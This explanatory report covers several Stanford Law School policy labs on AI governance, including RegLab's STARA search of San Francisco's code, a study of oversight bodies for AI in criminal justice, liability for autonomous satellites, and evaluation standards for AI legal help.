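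Congress had meanwhile created a task force to plan the National AI Research Resource, as the cloud came to be called. Its members included Fei-Fei Li, then co-director of HAI, which had campaigned for the idea and commissioned a blueprint meant to inform the task force. It is therefore hard to say how much the students' work influenced the recommendations that matched theirs. In January 2023 the task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years.

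The National Science Foundation opened a much smaller pilot in January 2024. It combines federal supercomputers with computing time and credits donated by companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, so AI Now's concern applies to part of it. The pilot also has a secure track for research on sensitive data. In 2023 and again in 2025, members of Congress introduced a bill to make the resource permanent. The Trump administration also backed the resource in its AI Action Plan, and in 2025 the foundation invited proposals for a centre to run it after the pilot.

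### RegLab's practicum and projects

In LAW 7102, the RegLab practicum, students work on the lab's current projects with its partner agencies, so the course has no fixed question. Stanford Law School's *Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab* lists it for every term of 2024–25 and 2025–26, at one to four units for law students and up to five for others. Applicants can send Ho a statement of interest at any time of year. The practicum can count towards the JD's experiential requirement and, since 2025–26, its professional writing requirement.

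The listing does not name any projects, and RegLab also employs data scientists, research fellows and postdoctoral researchers. Outsiders therefore usually cannot tell which work the enrolled students did.

At least one RegLab project grew out of the 2019 practicum. Ho explained on Stanford Legal's *AI in Government and Governing AI* (2024) that the team had spoken to the head of the federal office that hears Medicare appeals. The official later moved to the Department of Labor and asked Stanford for help with compensation claims from injured federal workers. RegLab built a tool that searches long medical files for evidence supporting a claim. Training it on past decisions would have made it repeat past mistakes, so senior examiners re-decided a set of old claims and marked the important evidence. Ho said a trial showed that the tool could make decisions more accurate. Christie Lawrence,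 then a third-year JD student, helped advise the department on responsible AI through RegLab and one of the school's legal clinics.

RegLab's work with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had a larger effect. The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so the researchers spent about a year developing a way to check for racial disparities without that information. They then found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at about three to five times the rate of other taxpayers, and that differences in under-reported income explained little of the gap. The disparity came from the existing system for selecting audits, not a new AI tool. Later in 2023, the IRS announced an overhaul of its audits of earned income tax credit claims, which had contributed heavily to the gap.

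### Searching San Francisco's laws

RegLab's best-documented recent project is a search of San Francisco's laws for outdated reporting duties. Over the decades, the city had passed hundreds of rules requiring departments to write regular reports, and nobody had a full list. Apolitical's *STARA how San Francisco used AI to clean up its municipal code* traces the project to one department that asked the City Attorney's Office which of the department's reports were obsolete. The office, which was already working with RegLab, expanded the question to the whole city government.

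A keyword search does this job badly. The word "report" appears in many provisions that require nothing, and a real duty may be written without it, as in a director "shall submit a statement". Ordinary AI search tools also struggle. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which standard tools correctly answered only 70% of yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law.

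RegLab's tool is called STARA, short for Statutory Research Assistant. Surani, Gailmard and colleagues (2025), in *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge*, describe three stages:

1. The software divides the legal code into small units and attaches the context that each one needs, such as headings, definitions and cross-references.
2. A large language model reads the units, decides whether each one fits the question and extracts the details.
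3. The system organises the results into a list that lawyers can check.

The first stage matters most for a text like this. A clause requiring "the Director" to file "the statement described in subsection (b)" every two years means little alone, but a model can classify it once it has the definition of "Director" and the text of subsection (b). Working through the whole code unit by unit can also produce a complete list, whereas a normal search tool returns only the passages that look most relevant.

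STARA searched about 16 million words of city law and found 528 required reports. Surani and colleagues say the system makes leading language models up to three times as accurate on complex searches as a general-purpose AI system, but that figure is the best case and comes from the tool's own developers. The three validation tasks on the project page, *What Is the Law?*, cover reports to Congress, federal crimes and San Francisco's commissions. None covers the city's reporting requirements, so the commissions task is the closest available check.

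On that task, STARA found all 111 commissions that the city already knew about and 33 more. If the known commissions were typical, this result would imply with 95% confidence that the tool misses at most about 2.7% of commissions, which would leave no more than four unfound in the code. But the known ones are probably easier to find, which is partly why people knew about them, so the true number could be higher. This risk is tolerable when cleaning up a code, because a missed provision stays in force. It would matter much more to a lawyer who needed every law that applied to a client.

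The City Attorney's Office then asked departments which reports still served a purpose, and in 2025 the city attorney, David Chiu, introduced a 351-page ordinance. It proposed to delete or merge 174 reports, about 36% of those the city could amend, according to the Daily Journal's *San Francisco uses AI to streamline municipal codes*. These included a report on newspaper racks due every two years and a quarterly report from a redevelopment agency that already had to report elsewhere. The Board of Supervisors still had to consider the proposed changes.

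Ho wrote the brief with seven RegLab staff members or fellows, and they don't credit any work to students in LAW 7102. STARA now covers federal statutes and regulations and the codes of all 50 states, according to Stanford RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions*. It is still in closed testing, and policymakers and researchers must ask the lab for access.

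## Policy labs on criminal justice, space and legal help

In 2025–26, three practicums outside RegLab worked on AI in criminal justice, outer space and legal aid. The criminal justice lab (LAW 810C) asked what kind of public body should oversee the AI tools that police, prosecutors and courts use. The space lab (LAW 810G) studied the law on satellites that steer themselves. In "AI for Legal Help" (LAW 809E), students design and test tools with courts and other organisations that give the public legal help.

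### Why police and courts struggle to assess AI

Robert Weisberg and Jonathan Wroblewski taught the criminal justice lab in autumn 2025. Its client was the AI task force of the Council on Criminal Justice, a nonpartisan policy organisation. Nathan Hecht, a former chief justice of the Texas Supreme Court, chairs the task force, whose members include police leaders, researchers, civil rights advocates and formerly incarcerated people. The council lists Wroblewski as a senior fellow and an adviser to the task force.

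The nine student authors included JD and LLM students, an undergraduate and a visitor from the University of Vienna. In *AI in Criminal Justice*, Astrachan, Kharel and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that the United States has thousands of separate police departments, prosecutors' offices and courts. Most are too small to employ anyone who can check how an AI product works, and vendors sell to them directly. An agency that saves time with a tool has a reason to overlook the tool's risks, because an error may harm a defendant rather than the agency.

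The report's best example is Draft One, a product from the body-camera company Axon that drafts police reports from camera footage. Dan Clark, a prosecutor in King County, Washington, told the students why he would not accept such reports. Axon had refused to tell him how often the tool made things up. The tool also "neutralizes" biased language, which could hide an officer's bias or misconduct. Clark also worried that officers would change how they worked, and might leave out a smell because a camera can't record it, or describe a victim's injuries aloud for the microphone.

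Clark's decision frustrated many of the county's 39 police agencies, but it also meant that one office had asked the difficult questions for all of them. Clark had no power to regulate police software but did not need it, because a report is of little use to the police if the prosecutor rejects it. Departments elsewhere are going ahead with AI, and officers in several New Jersey towns now use it to draft incident reports, according to News From The States' *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations* (2026).

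### Six criteria and four kinds of oversight body

The students wanted to know what sort of institution could do this checking for everyone. They judged existing institutions by six criteria:

- startup feasibility, or how easily and quickly a government can create the body;
- relevant expertise, which requires both members who understand criminal justice and AI and permanent staff who can test tools;
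- transparency and accessibility, including open meetings, public data and chances to comment;
- organisational stability, or whether the body can survive elections and budget cuts;
- policy influence, or whether agencies change what they do as a result of its work;
- responsiveness, which means reacting quickly to new tools while also tracking harms that build up slowly.

They then applied the criteria to four models, using documents and interviews with people who had worked in or studied some of the institutions.

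| Model | Examples | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal advisory committee | National Commission on Forensic Science; an FBI advisory board on shared police data | Quick to create; open meetings | Advice is not binding; easy to end |
| Legislative agency | Office of Technology Assessment; Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Research capacity; close to Congress | Far from daily police work; often slow or too general |
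| Sentencing commission | Federal, North Carolina and Minnesota commissions | Permanent staff; regular revision of guidelines | Needs a statute; narrow remit |
| Congressional committee | Joint Committee on Taxation; House and Senate Judiciary Committees | Lasting technical staff (joint committee) or power to draft laws (Judiciary) | Hard to set up (joint committee) or easy to dissolve (Judiciary subcommittee) |

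Federal agencies must reply to the GAO's recommendations but don't have to follow them. They carried out about 70% to 77% of them from 2019 to 2024. The FBI board's advice is also non-binding, and the board reported that the bureau had adopted 96% of its recommendations. Police departments have a strong reason to comply with the resulting standards because they can lose access to national crime databases if they don't. Among federal advisory committees overall, only 38% said they had contributed to a major policy change.

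These adoption rates are a rough guide to influence. People from law enforcement hold almost all the seats on the FBI board, and a board that mostly recommends what an agency already wants will have a high adoption rate without changing much. A body that asked police to give up a popular tool would probably have a lower rate.

### A forensic science commission and a sentencing commission

The report's clearest comparison is between the National Commission on Forensic Science and the US Sentencing Commission. The Department of Justice and the National Institute of Standards and Technology set up the forensic commission in 2013, with 30 appointed members and 10 who served because of their jobs. Specialist subcommittees did the detailed work between public meetings. On the commission's advice, the department told its laboratories to stop using the phrase "reasonable scientific certainty" in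 reports and testimony because it can make a finding sound more certain than the science supports.

The commission did well on expertise, openness and speed of creation, but its charter ran out in April 2017, soon after a new administration took office. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the official who created a committee normally decides whether to renew it. The forensic commission advised the Attorney General, and Attorney General Jeff Sessions could end it by letting the charter lapse. Astrachan and colleagues mistakenly write that Congress must renew such committees every two years, which understates the model's weakness.

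A sentencing commission is much harder to abolish. Congress created the federal one by statute in 1984 to write guidelines for judges. It has seven commissioners on staggered six-year terms and up to 100 research and professional staff. It can propose amendments every year, after public comment and hearings. Minnesota's commission typically meets every month, and its staff treat frequent departures from a guideline as a sign that the guideline may be wrong. Similarly, if officers in several departments kept overriding an AI tool's output, an AI oversight body could investigate whether the tool or the training was at fault.

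The federal commission had too few members to amend its guidelines from early 2019 until August 2022, so the students are too kind when they describe it as stable, with vacancies that have limited it "at times". The statute kept the commission in existence, but presidents and senators still had to fill its seats. The gap of three and a half years lasted almost as long as the forensic commission existed, and an AI body that could not update its standards for that long would be close to useless.

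### Why the students favoured a hybrid

None of the models did well on all six criteria, so the students recommend combining features from several. Their ideal body would be permanent, with members from across the justice system, a standing technical staff and a legal duty to work in the open. It would issue quick guidance on new tools and carry out slower audits of tools already in use.

The students would rely mainly on incentives. A state could, for example, fund body-camera software only for departments that test it before use, log its output and give defendants a way to correct errors. The students would reserve binding rules for narrower areas where the legal authority is clear, because such rules are harder to pass and slower to change.

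A hybrid is hard to design because some strengths and weaknesses have the same cause. An advisory committee needs no new law, so it is quick to create but also easy to end. No single design can have both that speed and the security of a statute, but a government could start with a committee and replace it with a statutory body later. The students come close to suggesting this when they advise matching the institution to the time horizon, but they don't provide a blueprint or say who should appoint the members or pay the staff.

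### From a federal body to a shared one

The lab's full title is *Governing the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Federal Criminal Justice (810C)*, and its original brief covered only federal agencies. The students at first assumed one federal body would be better than a separate one in every state. They changed their minds partly because a state or local body looked easier to create in the current political climate. Most policing, prosecution and sentencing also happens at the state and local level, where officials know their own laws and courts.

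They would still give the federal government the jobs that benefit from scale, such as setting common standards and evaluating products that vendors sell nationwide. For report-writing software, a federal body could measure how error rates change with accents and background noise. Each state could then decide whether officers must tell the court that AI drafted a report. Without federal testing and standards, small states might have no one able to run the tests, and vendors could concentrate on the states with the weakest rules.

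In a commentary with the same title as the report, Wroblewski (2026) draws a firmer conclusion than the students, calls for a dedicated governance body and criticises the White House's plan to override state AI laws. The plan may threaten this proposal less than it seems, because President Trump's executive order of December 2025, which called for such a plan, required it to exempt state laws on state governments' own purchase and use of AI. A state body that advised the state's police would probably fall within that exemption.

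### How far the evidence goes

Astrachan and colleagues compare nine institutions that differ in age, size, subject and legal power. With so few cases, almost any difference could explain why one lasted and another did not. The students acknowledge this problem in the case of the FBI board, and they tentatively attribute its success to its control over access to data.

Their last conclusion has the least evidence behind it. Only two of the nine institutions are state bodies, and both are sentencing commissions that have survived for decades. Wisconsin has twice created a sentencing commission and twice abolished it, most recently in 2007. A state legislature might have learned more about the risks from a study of that failure than from a third success.

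Another danger is that agencies will ignore a body that can only advise. The Office of Technology Assessment produced nearly 750 reports for Congress and had an excellent reputation, yet Congress stopped funding it in 1995. The GAO does better partly because agencies know that Congress, which controls their budgets, reads its work. A new AI body could have the same right to a reply and still get only a polite refusal. The proposal therefore depends heavily on grants and purchasing rules, and the report has less evidence on those than on the institutions. It covers its two examples, both federal grant programmes for policing, in a few sentences.

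### What the client did

The task force published its own guide, *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026), on 31 March, eight days after the date of the students' report. The guide takes an agency through five phases, from defining the problem to monitoring the tool after purchase. In the second phase, the agency rates the tool's risk and opportunity each as low or substantial. A tool that drafts police reports would probably count as a substantial risk, because the reports influence charges and contain sensitive personal data. If the only evidence of benefit came from the vendor, the opportunity would be low, and the guide's advice would be "generally avoid".

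The guide leaves most of this work to individual agencies, where the students think it will fail. For a substantial-risk tool, the task force wants independent experts to validate it and community representatives to join the assessment team. A police department with ten officers is unlikely to manage either. The task force lists central review bodies, shared services and the federal role as questions for future work, and asks how smaller agencies can get independent expertise. The acknowledgements thank Wroblewski but do not mention the students' lab.

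The task force has since kept to the same approach. In *Critical Case Studies* (2026), published in September, it applies the guide to hypothetical uses of AI by police, public defenders and prisons. RAND, its research partner, recommended independent testing and public disclosure in *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (2026). The client thus agrees with much of the students' view of the problem but has not endorsed their solution. It may still do so, since the 18-month programme announced in *Council Launches National Task Force to Guide Integration and Oversight of AI* (2025) would end around December 2026.

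### Autonomous satellites and the law

The space lab's client was The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government on space systems. According to Stanford Law School's *Governing Autonomous and AI Systems in Outer Space (810G)*, the two-quarter course covers AI-assisted satellite operations, spacecraft that service others in orbit and software that avoids collisions. Its first guest speaker was Tuana Yazici, who chairs a working group on AI at the International Institute of Space Law (IISL). Students also had to read the group's recommendations for regulating AI in space. IISL's *Final Report of the Working Group on Legal Aspects of AI* (2025) covers legal questions as varied as autonomous weapons in orbit and the use of European data protection principles for AI-driven space systems.

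Liability for a collision depends mainly on the 1972 Liability Convention, a treaty that makes countries responsible for the damage their space objects cause. The responsible country is the "launching state", which means any country that launches an object, arranges the launch, or whose territory or facilities are used for it. Several countries can therefore be liable for one satellite, even if a private company operates it.

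Liability under the convention depends on where the damage occurs. If a satellite falls on a house, the launching state must pay whether or not anyone was careless. If it hits another satellite in orbit, the launching state pays only if the collision was its fault or the fault of people for whom it is responsible. The convention does not define fault, and there is little practice to show what it means, since neither Russia nor the United States made a claim under the convention when a dead Russian satellite destroyed a working American one in 2009.

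Autonomous software makes fault harder to prove. Suppose two satellites are on course to collide, and each one's software steers it upward to avoid the other, so they still collide. No person chose either manoeuvre, and software is not a person for whom a state can be responsible. A claimant would instead have to argue that an operator was careless in testing or supervising the software, or in failing to tell the other operator how it would behave.

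That argument requires records of the tracking data each satellite received, the software version it was running, the risk level at which it was set to move and the commands it sent. With these records, an investigator could run the same data through the same software to see whether it made the same choice. But each system might pass this test on its own, because climbing was a sensible response to the data it had. The failure resulted from the systems' combined choices, so regulators would also need to test different operators' systems together before launch.

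Human operators have coordination problems too. In 2019 the European Space Agency moved one of its satellites to avoid a SpaceX satellite, after a fault in SpaceX's paging system stopped its staff from seeing an updated warning. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a site on defence and foreign policy, proposes that the law should accept instant consultation between automated systems as a way to prevent collisions. It also calls for US policy to identify when an automated system has made a decision. The second proposal is easier to carry out and would help with the first, since an operator can't plan around another satellite's software without knowing that software makes the decisions.

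### Quality standards for AI legal help

Margaret Hagan and Nóra Al Haider have taught "AI for Legal Help" since 2023–24 through the law school's Legal Design Lab. The class works on problems such as eviction and debt, which many people face without a lawyer. Student teams work with legal aid groups and courts to find tasks where AI might help, then design a prototype and a plan to evaluate it. *Demand Letter AI* (Stanford Legal Design Lab, 2025) describes one team's work in 2024–25 on letters asking landlords for disability accommodations, such as permission to keep an assistance animal in a building that bans pets. By 2026 the course had moved further towards building and testing complete systems, according to *AI for Legal Help 2026 Class Report* (Hagan and Al Haider, 2026).

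A team must decide what makes a good AI answer before it can test one. Passing a bar exam is a poor guide, because a tenant with an eviction notice needs to know what to do and by when. According to Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Quality Metrics for AI at Justice Tasks*, Hagan proposed quality criteria in 2023 and asked legal help experts to evaluate them. The lab then interviewed more experts and users to expand and rank the list. Hagan later used this research in *Measuring What Matters* to create a rubric for scoring legal answers.

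The lab's main evaluation works like a game. Justice professionals read a legal question with an AI system's answer, rate the answer and explain their reasoning aloud, according to Stanford Legal Design Lab's *AI & Access to Justice Initiative*. The ratings give the lab a labelled set of good and bad answers, and the explanations help it refine its criteria. The researchers are also looking at which criteria a computer could check safely. Separately, students and staff interview members of the public about using AI for legal problems.

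The spoken explanations matter because simple agreement between raters can be misleading. Suppose two legal aid lawyers each read 200 answers and each marks 20 as harmful, but only five of those are the same. They still agree on 170 of the 200, or 85%, mostly because they both pass the easy cases. Two people who each flagged 10% of answers at random would agree about 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that removes the agreement expected by chance, is

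$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.17$$

where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. These lawyers barely share a standard for harm, and a company that failed a test based on their ratings could reasonably complain. If the recordings showed that one lawyer counted an out-of-date phone number as harmful and the other did not, the lab could rewrite the criterion and try again.

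Most US states restrict legal advice to licensed lawyers, so it is unclear whether a chatbot may advise tenants. A state could use standards like these to allow tools that pass a published test, much as Utah has let some new kinds of legal service operate under supervision since 2020. Consumer protection agencies could check advertising against the same test. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission acted against DoNotPay, which had promoted a "robot lawyer", partly because the company had not tested whether its service matched a human lawyer's work.

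A regulator testing legal answers would do better to make a few criteria, such as correct deadlines, pass-or-fail and use the rest to compare the answers that pass, rather than simply average all the criteria. Suppose there are ten criteria, each worth up to five points. An answer that is clear, kind and well organised but gives the wrong deadline for responding to an eviction case scores five on nine criteria and one on the tenth, for an average of 4.6. A plainer answer with the right deadline scores four on everything and averages 4.0. The first answer ranks higher, although a tenant who followed it could lose the case by default.
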